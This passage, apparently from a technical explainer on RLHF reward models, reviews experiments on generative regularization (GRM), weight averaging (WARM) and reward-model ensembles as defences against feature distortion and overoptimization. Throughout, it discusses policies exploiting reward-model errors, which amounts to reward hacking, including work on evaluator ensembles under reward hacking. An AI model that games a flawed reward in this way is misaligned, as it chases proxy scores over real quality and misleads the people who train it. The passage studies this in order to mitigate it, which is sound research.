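The largest gains are on HHH-Alignment, which is a small test. The 8.4-point gain at 40,000 training pairs amounts to about 19 more test pairs judged correctly, and the 6.4-point gain at 400,000 to about 14. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the test pairs, these gains are about 2.9 and 2.1 standard errors. They are unlikely to be pure chance, especially as there were also gains on MT-Bench, but their exact size is uncertain.

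Yang and colleagues say that GRM helps most when data are scarce. The in-distribution gain does shrink with more data, from 2.9 to 2.7 to 1.1 points, but the OOD gains don't shrink steadily. They are 6.8, 8.4 and 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.1, 3.9 and 2.2 on MT-Bench. These results don't fit easily with a simple account in which GRM repairs distortion, because fine-tuning did worse than a frozen backbone only with 8,000 pairs, yet GRM's OOD gains over fine-tuning were about as large with 400,000. Fine-tuning may still damage some features in the larger run while improving others.

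The default GRM also has a nonlinear reward head, whereas the ordinary model's head is linear. The text loss still seems to matter. Setting α to zero removes that loss but keeps the nonlinear head, and this gave lower OOD accuracy than moderate values of α. Raising α to 0.1 also lowered OOD accuracy. Adding another layer to the head slightly raised accuracy on MT-Bench and RewardBench and lowered it on HHH-Alignment.

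### Results on RewardBench

The comparison is cleaner on RewardBench because Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head there. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the benchmark's four groups. Both versions of GRM were trained with the SFT loss.

| Backbone | Training pairs | Ordinary | Ensemble | GRM, linear head | GRM, nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
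| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 77.6 |

Models trained with the text loss scored higher than the ordinary model in every row. About 60% of the ten-point gain for Mistral with 40,000 pairs comes from the reasoning group, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5% with the linear head. Scores in that group swing widely with small changes in training. Label smoothing, which discourages a model from being too confident, reached 79.7% there without the text loss, while requiring a larger score gap for pairs with clearer preferences lowered accuracy to 43.6%.

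GRM also lost several comparisons. With Gemma and 400,000 pairs, the nonlinear version scored 65.2% on reasoning, about the same as the ordinary model (65.3%) and well below the ensemble (71.3%) and label smoothing (77.4%). Its overall average was slightly below the ensemble's. With 40,000 pairs, the linear version trained with reference-free DPO scored 61.7% overall, almost three points below the ordinary model, because its reasoning accuracy fell to 51.2%. With Mistral and 400,000 pairs, no version of GRM matched the ordinary model's 86.7% on safety.

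The harder chat comparisons matter most for the distortion theory, and the ordinary Gemma model scored 38.0% on them. GRM raised this to 40.1% with a linear head and 42.1% with a nonlinear one, both still worse than guessing. The text loss may have preserved some features, but it didn't stop the model from relying on a misleading cue.

In one larger test, Yang and colleagues trained GRM from Llama 3 8B on a public collection of about 700,000 comparisons, using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. It averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, while FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an ordinary reward model trained from the same base model and data, averaged 84.7%. GRM was more accurate on reasoning (92.3% versus 86.4%) but slightly less accurate on ordinary chat (98.6% versus 99.4%). A different team trained FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

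### Do other teams find the same gain?

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) added the SFT loss to reward models built on two Llama models and trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They also tried freezing some of the backbone's parameters. In a generative version, which needs no reward head, they gave the language model both responses and trained it to write "A" or "B" for the better one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

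| Backbone | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (ID) | RewardBench (OOD) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 8B | With SFT loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 8B | Partly frozen | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3B | Ordinary | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3B | With SFT loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
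| Llama 3B | Partly frozen | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The SFT loss helped the 8B model on all three tests and hurt the 3B model on all three. Size alone can't explain this, because Gemma 2B is smaller than either and benefited in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Partial freezing had a similar effect, slightly improving the 8B model's OOD accuracy and clearly lowering the 3B model's. This suggests that the 8B model's pretrained features may have been more useful for judging responses, so that staying near them helped, which would match the linear theory. However, a badly chosen text-loss weight for the 3B model could produce the same result. The differences are also small, and each accuracy on the 1,000-pair in-distribution test has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

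In Wang and colleagues' table, the generative models had the highest out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with both backbones, although they did worse than ordinary models in distribution. On unfamiliar text, dropping the reward head worked better than keeping it and protecting the backbone from its effects. The two designs differ in more than the head, since a generative model receives both responses at once and can compare them directly.

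Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a less favorable result in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained GRM on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with text-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Its average RewardBench score ranged from about 45% to 65% and was below the ordinary model's at every weight. They conclude that training is unstable because the goals of writing text and scoring responses conflict.

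Most of that range is a poor test of GRM as designed, because three of the four weights are at least ten times the default, and Yang and colleagues had already found 0.1 too high. Zhang and colleagues presumably also kept the preference loss at full weight, since in the original formula a weight of 1 would remove it and a weight of 10 would reverse its sign. For a 200-token response, a weight of 10 would make the text term about 200, compared with a preference loss of 0.69.

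Their result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss because that is the default weight for GRM with a nonlinear head, and Yang and colleagues had reported a 2.3-point gain for that version with the same backbone, training source and number of pairs. The disappointing result suggests that this gain is fragile. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because Zhang and colleagues used half the learning rate and this was a single run on a benchmark with volatile reasoning scores.

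The same paper's results on the other OOD tests are more favorable to GRM, which scores 75.1% on HHH-Alignment and 72.8% on MT-Bench after training on 40,000 pairs. The other methods' scores match Yang and colleagues' exactly but GRM's don't, so Zhang and colleagues appear to have rerun only GRM. If so, they reproduced almost all of GRM's gain on MT-Bench and a little over half of its gain on HHH-Alignment.

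Released GRM models were also tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates correctness from style. In its hard comparisons, the better response is concise and the worse one is detailed. The Llama 3 8B model trained with the SFT loss scored 83.5% on the easy comparisons, where the detailed response is better, and 48.6% on the hard ones. Four reward models from other developers that also give a single score reached between 46.6% and 53.0% on the hard comparisons. These models had different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the text loss, but they do show that a strong GRM model can still favor style over correctness about as often as its competitors.

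### Preserved features or a useful second task?

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to less feature distortion and less overfitting. They do not report how far the hidden states moved during training or how well the model could still generate text with its language-model head afterward. GRM's gain might come from features that the text loss preserved, or from new features that the model learned from it.

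The two-axis example shows how a text loss could preserve features. Suppose the network has a second head that starts at 1 and is trained with a squared loss to keep reproducing the pretrained feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. If the training text varies along both axes, the second head can reproduce the feature only if its two weights keep their 3-to-4 ratio. Any reward head that fits the familiar axis is then also correct on the new one. Like the earlier extensions, this is not a published result.

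Preference data can provide such text even if the two responses in each pair differ only along the familiar axis. The preference loss depends only on how the responses differ, but the text loss applies to the whole chosen response, so it can protect features that the comparisons don't test, such as knowledge of a topic on which both responses are equally good.

The text loss protects the feature less if the text varies only along the familiar axis, because the second head can shrink as the feature grows and still reproduce the right output. The trained model then predicts 0.93 on the new axis, compared with 0.81 without the text loss and a true value of 1.6. If this account is right, broad text should protect features at least as well as text from the preference data.

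Yang and colleagues tested this by applying the text loss to an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, including web pages, books and scientific papers. With 400,000 pairs, the model scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench, about the same as the standard GRM. Since this text is unrelated to the preference task, the result is the paper's best evidence for preservation. With 40,000 pairs, pretraining text produced almost all of GRM's gain on MT-Bench but only half of its gain on HHH-Alignment (74.5%, compared with 78.7% for GRM and 70.3% for the ordinary model). The 4.2-point gap between pretraining text and GRM on HHH-Alignment is about nine test pairs, so it only weakly suggests that preference data teach the backbone something more.

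Other results fit better with the idea that GRM's losses help through learning rather than preservation. A pure preservation penalty, such as anchoring, is zero when training begins and takes effect only after the hidden states have moved, whereas GRM's losses affect the backbone from the first step. The DPO loss trains the language-model head to separate chosen from rejected responses, which is also the reward model's task. With 400,000 pairs, it did as well as the SFT loss, even though it tends to move the backbone away from its pretrained state.

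In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) use a similar combination of losses, adding a constraint on token probabilities to reward-model training, and report that it worked on five datasets. In their account, the token-level loss trains the model's internal preferences, while the reward loss trains the layer that maps them to a score. The benefit would then come from supervising the backbone more closely, whether or not its original features are preserved.

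Wang and colleagues' own method applies the text loss before preference training. Their generative model first learns to write both responses to a prompt, without being told which is better, and then learns to choose between them. In a test on summaries with 5,000 labeled comparisons, a reward model without the first stage reached 56.5% accuracy. Training first on 100,000 examples with no summaries raised this to 67.4%, and using 100,000 pairs of summaries instead raised it to 74.7%. The second stage had no text loss to hold the features in place, so the gain must come from what the model learned in the first. The extra seven points from training on summaries also show that it matters what the text is about.

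A second training task can help even if it doesn't involve generating text. Zhang and colleagues replaced GRM's language-model head with one that predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback plus HelpSteer2, which contains human ratings of such qualities, the model's ordinary reward head scored 72.9% in distribution, 77.4% on HHH-Alignment and 73.0% on MT-Bench. These scores are close to the standard GRM's, though the extra ratings give this model an advantage.

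The text loss might also work by limiting how much the hidden states vary. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) identifies large variation in the hidden states as a major cause of overconfidence in reward models. Since the language-model head must still be able to use those states, GRM may limit their variation whether or not it preserves any particular knowledge.

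Fitting new linear heads to unfamiliar comparisons could help separate these explanations. If these heads did better on GRM's features than on both the pretrained features and an ordinary reward model's, the text loss would have helped the backbone learn something new.

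## What does averaging the weights of several reward models do?

A developer can train several reward models and average their weights into one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reward models for summaries. Averaging raised accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by roughly a percentage point or less, but a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat a policy trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging mainly removes errors that differ between training runs, so it should do little to reduce distortion that all the runs share.

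### How WARM works

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, freeze it, and fit a linear reward head to its hidden states.
2. Starting from that backbone and head, fine-tune M reward models on the same comparisons, with small differences between the runs.
3. Average the M sets of weights entry by entry: φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

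Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model the same size as each original. A developer who averages six models has to train all six, but scoring a response then takes only one pass through the network. An ensemble, which averages the six models' scores rather than their weights, needs six passes.

The first step is linear probing, so every run follows LP-FT. Ramé and colleagues chose LP-FT to limit feature distortion, citing Kumar and colleagues, and to make the models easier to average by keeping their features closer to the starting point. They report no version of WARM with a random head, and the single models in their comparisons also start from the fitted head. WARM's gains are therefore in addition to any gains from LP-FT and give no direct evidence about the damage from random heads.

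The runs have to differ because averaging identical models would achieve nothing. Each run uses a different data order, one of three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001) and one of two dropout rates (the share of the network's units switched off at random during training). Ramé and colleagues also start some runs from earlier checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning, at 8,000 or 10,000 steps instead of 12,000. They call this variant Baklava because a diagram of the runs separating and rejoining is diamond-shaped, like the pastry.

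Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model run takes less compute than training several models, but it helped less. Late checkpoints of one run are too similar to add much, and early ones are less accurate.

### When averaging works

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. In the two-axis example, runs that start with heads of −2 and 2 both fit the training data perfectly. The first ends with a head of −2 and a weight of −0.6 on the familiar axis, and the second ends with 2 and 0.6. The runs learned the same rule on that axis, because flipping both signs leaves the product of head and weight unchanged. But the head and the weight each average to zero, so the averaged network gives every input a score of zero. Large networks have many more symmetries of this kind, since swapping two neurons together with their connections also leaves the output unchanged.

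Averaging works when the models are linearly mode connected. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines this by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring how far the error rises on the way. If it hardly rises, the two networks are linearly connected. Ramé and colleagues use a version based on accuracy. If A is accuracy on a test set, then for every t between 0 and 1,

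A((1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂) ≥ (1 − t)A(φ₁) + tA(φ₂).

The network halfway between two models must therefore be at least as accurate as the two are on average.

Two networks are more likely to be linearly connected if they share the early part of their training. *Model Merging* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers copied a partly trained image network and trained the two copies on differently ordered data. If the network was copied after an early point in training, the copies ended up in the same linearly connected region. Shared pretraining has a similar effect on fine-tuned models. According to Ramé and colleagues, networks trained from scratch usually aren't linearly connected, even if they start from the same random weights.

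Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee that fine-tuned models can be averaged well, though. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks and found pairs for which the loss rose sharply along the straight line between their weights. The models formed clusters, with these rises between clusters but not within them, and the clusters generalized differently on specially built test sets. This is awkward for WARM, because reward models that rely on different cues would be the most valuable to combine but may also be the hardest to average. Developers can check whether averaging worked by measuring the averaged model's accuracy before they use it.

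Even when a straight path between two models' weights works, its midpoint may not be the best combination. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that a curved path sometimes connects two models better than a straight one.

### Averaging weights and averaging scores

When the models are close together, the weight average behaves almost exactly like an ensemble. Write φ̄ for the average weights and g for the gradient of the score at φ̄. To first order, model i's score is

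r(x; φᵢ) ≈ r(x; φ̄) + g · (φᵢ − φ̄).

The differences φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero, so averaging the models' scores gives r(x; φ̄), the score of the averaged model, plus a remainder that grows roughly with the square of the distance between the models. Halving that distance cuts the difference between averaging scores and averaging weights to about a quarter.

In the two-axis network the gap has an exact formula. The score on the familiar axis is the head v times the feature weight b, and

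(average v) × (average b) = average of vb − covariance of v and b.

The left side is the weight average's score, and the first term on the right is the ensemble's. Take the runs that start with heads of 0 and 1. They end with heads of 1.02 and 1.25 and feature weights of 1.18 and 0.96. The ensemble scores 1.20 on the familiar axis and the weight average scores 1.21. For the runs that start at −2 and 2, the covariance is 1.2, which cancels the whole score. (This application to the example is not a published result.)

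Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used the similarity to ensembles to work out which errors averaging can reduce. For squared error, the expected error of an average of M models is

bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M + a term for the distance between the models.

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much a single run's prediction differs from that average, and covariance measures how far two runs deviate in the same direction. If the variance were 1 and the covariance 0.5 (invented values), averaging six models would reduce their combined contribution to the error from 1 to 0.58, and adding more models would never bring it below 0.5. Averaging more models does not change the bias. More varied runs have lower covariance, but they also tend to be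 farther apart, which raises the last term.

### Features that only some runs learn

The two methods differ most on features that some runs learn and others miss. To show this, WARM uses a simplified model from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. In this model, each run's backbone either learns a feature completely or ignores it, and the head gives weight to exactly the features the backbone learned. Let f be 1 if a run learned a given feature and 0 if it did not, and let p be the share of runs that learned it.

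In a single run, the feature's contribution to the score is proportional to f × f, with one factor from the head and one from the backbone. Since f is 0 or 1, this product equals f. Averaging the scores of many runs therefore scales the feature's contribution by p, the fraction of runs in which f is 1. Averaging the models' weights first replaces f with p in both the head and the backbone, which scales the contribution by p².

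| Share of runs that learn the feature | Weight in the ensemble | Weight after averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The difference, p − p², is again the covariance between head and backbone. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, but one learned by only one run in five almost disappears from the weight average. Ramé and colleagues note that if a network had L layers that all behaved this way, the feature's weight would be p to the power L.

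These figures assume a very large number of runs. With M runs, the expected weight after averaging is p² + p(1 − p)/M. For p = 0.2, that is 0.12 with two runs and 0.067 with six, so averaging only a few runs suppresses rare features less than in the table.

This explains how averaging could help with wrong labels. To fit a mislabelled comparison, a reward model has to memorize some detail of it that outweighs the general features favoring the better response. Suppose every run learns general features that contribute 1 in favor of the better response, and a memorized detail contributes 2 against it. A run that memorized the detail scores the pair at 1 − 2 = −1 and reproduces the wrong label. If 60% of the runs memorized it, the ensemble scores the pair at 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, which is still wrong. The weight average scores it at 1 − 0.6² × 2 = 0.28 and ranks the pair correctly.

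Averaging also suppresses useful features that few runs learn. If only a fifth of the runs learn to check whether a summary is accurate, averaging the weights of all the runs suppresses that skill as strongly as it would suppress a memorized mistake found in a fifth of them.

### Accuracy with clean and swapped labels

Ramé and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts written by versions of GPT-3. A larger language model, PaLM-L, labelled the comparisons in place of human annotators. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test has 92,000 comparisons between summaries by several other models, some already trained with reinforcement learning. The test therefore changes which models wrote the summaries, a milder shift than from chat to mathematics.

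Single reward models scored about 76% on this test. Averaging the weights of two models gave higher accuracy than the mean of their separate accuracies, as linear mode connectivity requires, but the gain was less than a point. Averages of up to ten models stayed below about 77%. The standard error is 0.14 points, so the test can detect such gains, but they are small compared with the effect of model size. A larger reward model, trained as a referee, reached 80.1%.

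The small gain suggests that the runs mostly make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error. If the errors of six models with 76% accuracy were independent, averaging would raise accuracy to about 88%. A rise to 77% would mean that only about 14% of the error variance is specific to a run. This rough calculation counts noise in the test labels, which no reward model could remove, as shared error.

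To study memorization, Ramé and colleagues then swapped a quarter of the training labels. Single models reproduced roughly a third to a half of the swapped labels, depending on the run. Accuracy on new comparisons from the same source was about 77%, which suggests that a model that had memorized nothing would have matched only about 23% of the swapped labels.

The weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did, by up to about six points. It was slightly worse on correctly labelled training pairs, about equal or better on new in-distribution pairs, and better on OOD pairs. The p² argument predicts this order, because memorized details help only on the training data. But averaging repaired only a small part of the damage from swapping the labels, which had lowered OOD accuracy by about five points. Its OOD lead over the ensemble was at most about two points.

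The swapped labels were also random. Real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as favoring longer answers, and the models from many runs would learn these mistakes as general rules.

### Choosing and training with the averaged model

The benefits were clearer when Ramé and colleagues optimized against the reward models. They evaluated the results with the referee model, which scores each summary and plays a role similar to a gold reward, and with PaLM-L, which picks the better of two summaries.

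For best-of-n, one policy wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts and another wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. The referee gave higher scores to the summaries chosen by averages of two and six models than to those chosen by either of the two best single models or an ensemble of those two. Scores ran from about 3 to 7, and the lead over the best single model was at most roughly 0.35 with clean labels and 0.6 with swapped ones. When the referee also supplied the training labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the lead was at most about 0.13.

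Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. The referee's score rose and then collapsed for every reward model, but it peaked higher and collapsed later with an averaged model. With PaLM-L as the judge, the policy trained for 3,500 steps on the six-model average had a win rate of 99.8% against the starting policy and 79.4% against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, possibly because the last four models were less accurate. The best KL penalty was weaker for the average than for a single model, so the policy could move farther from its starting point before its summaries got worse.

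Several choices in the experiment limit what the 79.4% can show:

- PaLM-L also made the training labels. The win rate measures agreement with the labeller that the reward models were imitating, and no people judged the summaries.
- Ramé and colleagues ranked their ten reward models by accuracy on the OOD test and averaged the best ones. The single-model baseline had the same advantage, since it was the top model in that ranking. But a developer would need labelled comparisons from the new source to copy the procedure, and could train on them instead.
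- They tested ensembles of only two models because of the cost. The average of two did beat the ensemble of two, but nobody can tell from these results how an average of six compares with an ensemble of six.

A one-point gain in accuracy is consistent with a win rate of 79.4%, because accuracy counts ordinary pairs equally, while training pushes a policy toward the responses that a reward model overrates most. A few large errors specific to one run barely affect its accuracy, but the policy can exploit them. Accuracy was also an unreliable guide in the best-of-n tests, where the second-best model on the OOD test chose better summaries than the best one for one of the two policies.

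Lin and colleagues suggest another way that averaging can improve choices. They found that an image model made by interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong. They illustrate this with a photograph of a brown dog on grass. One model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because in its training data cows stand on grass. The other gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because camels are brown. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so dog ranks highest.

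If two reward models both prefer the worse of two responses, an ensemble that averages their scores does too. With three or more responses, the ensemble can prefer the best one even when neither model does, since each model may overrate a different bad response. This could help in best-of-n without raising pairwise accuracy, though Ramé and colleagues did not test for it.

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the average still uses many misleading cues, but each has less influence because the models rely on different ones, whereas WARM's is that the average drops the cues that few runs share. Lin and colleagues also found that an overconfident model can dominate an average because its scores are larger. Training the fine-tuned model to be less confident before averaging raised accuracy by about 1.9 points over five image test sets. Reward models trained with different learning rates might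 also differ in the scale of their scores.

### Errors that every run shares

WARM's explanation assumes that features every run learns will be reliable on new text. That is doubtful when all the runs train on the same comparisons. If longer summaries usually win in the training data, every run can learn to reward length, in which case p is 1 and averaging does not reduce the bias. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this example.

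The earlier analysis by Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Averaging helps when the test inputs look different from the training inputs, because separate runs then produce models with different predictions. It fails when the relation between a cue and the label changes. In their example, a dataset of colored digits, the link between color and label reverses at test time, and both the averaged models and the individual models fail. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pose a similar problem for a reward model that has learned to favor detail.

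Feature distortion can belong to either kind of error. In the two-axis example, runs that start with heads of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 all end with a head of about 1.02 and predict about 0.81 on the new axis, where the correct value is 1.6. Averaging their weights or their scores gives 0.81 again. The runs that start at 0 and 1 predict 0.81 and 1.00, and their average predicts 0.91, which is no closer to 1.6 than its members are on average. The distortion comes from what the training data leave out, which is the same for every run.

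In a real network, random heads would also push each run's hidden states in a different direction, and averaging could cancel some of this movement. Suppose every run moves the weights 3 units in a shared direction and 4 units in its own random direction, with all these directions at right angles to each other. Each model ends 5 units from the pretrained weights, while the average of six ends 3.4 units away and keeps the full 3 units of shared movement. But separate random heads would also make the models harder to average, so WARM gives every run the same fitted head.

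The hidden states probably behave similarly. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a 2023 finding that when two models are linearly connected, the features of the averaged model at each layer tend to be close to the average of the two models' features. So if all the runs have distorted a feature in the same way, the averaged model should have the same distortion.

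Ramé and colleagues trained reward models only from a shared fitted head. An experiment could separate the two effects by also training a set from a shared random head, then comparing single models and averages from both sets on unfamiliar text. If averaging closed the gap between the sets, the harm from the random head would be mostly specific to each run.

### Later merged reward models

*UMM-RM* (2025) merges parts of a reward model rather than several complete ones. It first expands the model into a mixture of experts, a network with parallel versions of some layers, and then merges the experts. The aim is to benefit from specialized components while limiting overoptimization. The paper groups WARM with ensembles and criticizes such methods because they often need more resources for training or inference, though WARM needs more only for training.

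Ramé and colleagues also propose averaging models trained with DPO. Each of these models is both a policy and an implicit reward model, so averaging the weights of two of them merges their policies and their reward models at once. The researchers suggest merging reward models trained on data from different groups of annotators, weighting the models unequally to suit different users.

Weight averaging requires all the models to share an architecture and pretraining, whereas an ensemble can combine unrelated models. The averaged model also produces only one score, so a developer can't see, as they could with an ensemble, whether the individual models disagree about a response.

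## What do ensembles of reward models fix, and what do they leave?

Unlike a weight average, an ensemble shows where its reward models disagree about a response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used that disagreement to prevent overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles helped less on human preference data, because all the members shared some errors, which the policy kept exploiting. Members that start from the same backbone are likely to share more errors, including any feature distortion that doesn't depend on the head's random initialization.

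### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores of M reward models into one reward:

- The mean is (r₁ + … + r_M)/M.
- The worst case is the lowest of the M scores.
- The variance penalty is the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

The worst-case and variance-penalty rules are conservative because they give a low reward to a response the members disagree on. The table applies all three rules to invented scores from five members, with λ = 0.5.

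| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Bad | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.20 | 0 | −1.68 |

One faulty member is enough to raise the bad response's mean score above the good one's, but both conservative rules still rank the good response higher. If all five members scored the bad response 6, every rule would rank it higher.

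The conservative rules also need scores with a common zero point. Since comparisons determine only differences in reward, one member might score every response to some prompt 10 points lower than the others. The lowest score would always come from that member, and the ensemble would behave like a single model on that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small loss on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps every member's scores centered near zero. Ranking responses by their mean score doesn't require this correction, since a constant shift changes every response's mean equally.

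Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula,

−β log[average of e^(−r/β)].

This is the lowest value an adversary could reach by shifting weight toward low-scoring members, if each shift adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. It approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest member's score as β shrinks toward zero. For normally distributed scores, the formula becomes a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

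The bad response's scores are far from normally distributed. At β = 1 (λ = 0.5), the exact formula gives 0.22, while the variance penalty gives −1.68, lower than any member's score. Five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at about 71% even when the scores are normally distributed, so the penalty on any single response is imprecise.

### Conservative rules under optimization

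Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' experimental design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Most of the ensembles had five members, all trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the random initial weights of their heads and the order of their training data. Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators.

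The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles reached a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither conservative rule overoptimized in this range. The mean did overoptimize with noisy labels, as the example of one faulty member would suggest.

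Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold reward.

Disagreement among the members during PPO helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean and about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward responses that some members rated much higher than other members did.

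Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth helped little. The gains also held for proxy reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

These results are encouraging for the distortion problem because the members had different random heads, and an ensemble can average out errors that differ between heads. But the members also saw their data in different orders, and Coste and colleagues did not train an ensemble from one shared starting head, so the heads' contribution is unknown. The wrong labels in their data were random, as in the WARM experiments, so the results don't cover biases that annotators share.

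### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Averaging scores, like averaging weights, removes only the errors that the members don't share. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two members have a correlation of c, the variance and covariance terms given earlier for weight averaging add up to

c + (1 − c)/M.

This is the error variance of the mean score. The table's last column gives the average variance among five members' scores for the same response, which is (1 − c)(M − 1)/M.

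| Correlation c | Error variance of the mean, 5 members | Error variance of the mean, 100 members | Variance among 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With a correlation of 0.2 between members, an ensemble of five is equivalent to about 2.8 independent models. With a correlation of 0.8, it is equivalent to about 1.2, and expanding it to a hundred members would barely increase that number.

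The two columns for five members add up to 1 in every row, so disagreement reflects only the part of the error that averaging removes. At a correlation of 0.8, the members agree closely, but their mean is almost as wrong as a single model. A variance penalty makes little difference there because it depends only on the 0.16 of the error that averaging removes, not on the 0.84 that remains.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone can never reveal a shared error. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate members would give if long answers really were that much better. These cases can be distinguished only with an outside measure of quality.

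They also bound how much quality best-of-n loses by choosing the highest-scoring response instead of the truly best one. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the mean score's error has variance v, the expected loss is at most

2√(2v log n).

Compared with a single model, five members lower this bound by 40% at a correlation of 0.2 and by 8% at 0.8.

In an audit of existing reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between the members' errors. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and their own theory shows that random mistakes in that model look exactly like errors that all the members share.

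In another test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 using the worst-case score and 9 using the best single model. The policy got only 3% of its attempts right, so there were too few correct answers to show which rule is best. The ensemble of five was still 2.8 percentage points more accurate than its members were on average.

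Feature distortion can be a shared error of this kind. In the two-axis example, a response with one unit on the new axis has a true reward of 1.6, but averaging the runs that start with heads of 0 and 1 gives it a score of 0.91. The variance penalty gives it 0.90, and the worst case gives it 0.81. All three rules therefore rank it below a response with one unit on the familiar axis, which both members correctly score 1.2.

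The conservative rules slightly increase the error here. Distortion has already lowered the unfamiliar response's score, and the rules lower it further. They are useful when some members overrate unfamiliar text, but not when all of them underrate it. (This application to the example is not a published result.)

### Different pretraining or different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from the backbone. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every version five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

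They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these reward models. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from different pretraining runs, while those of a finetune ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

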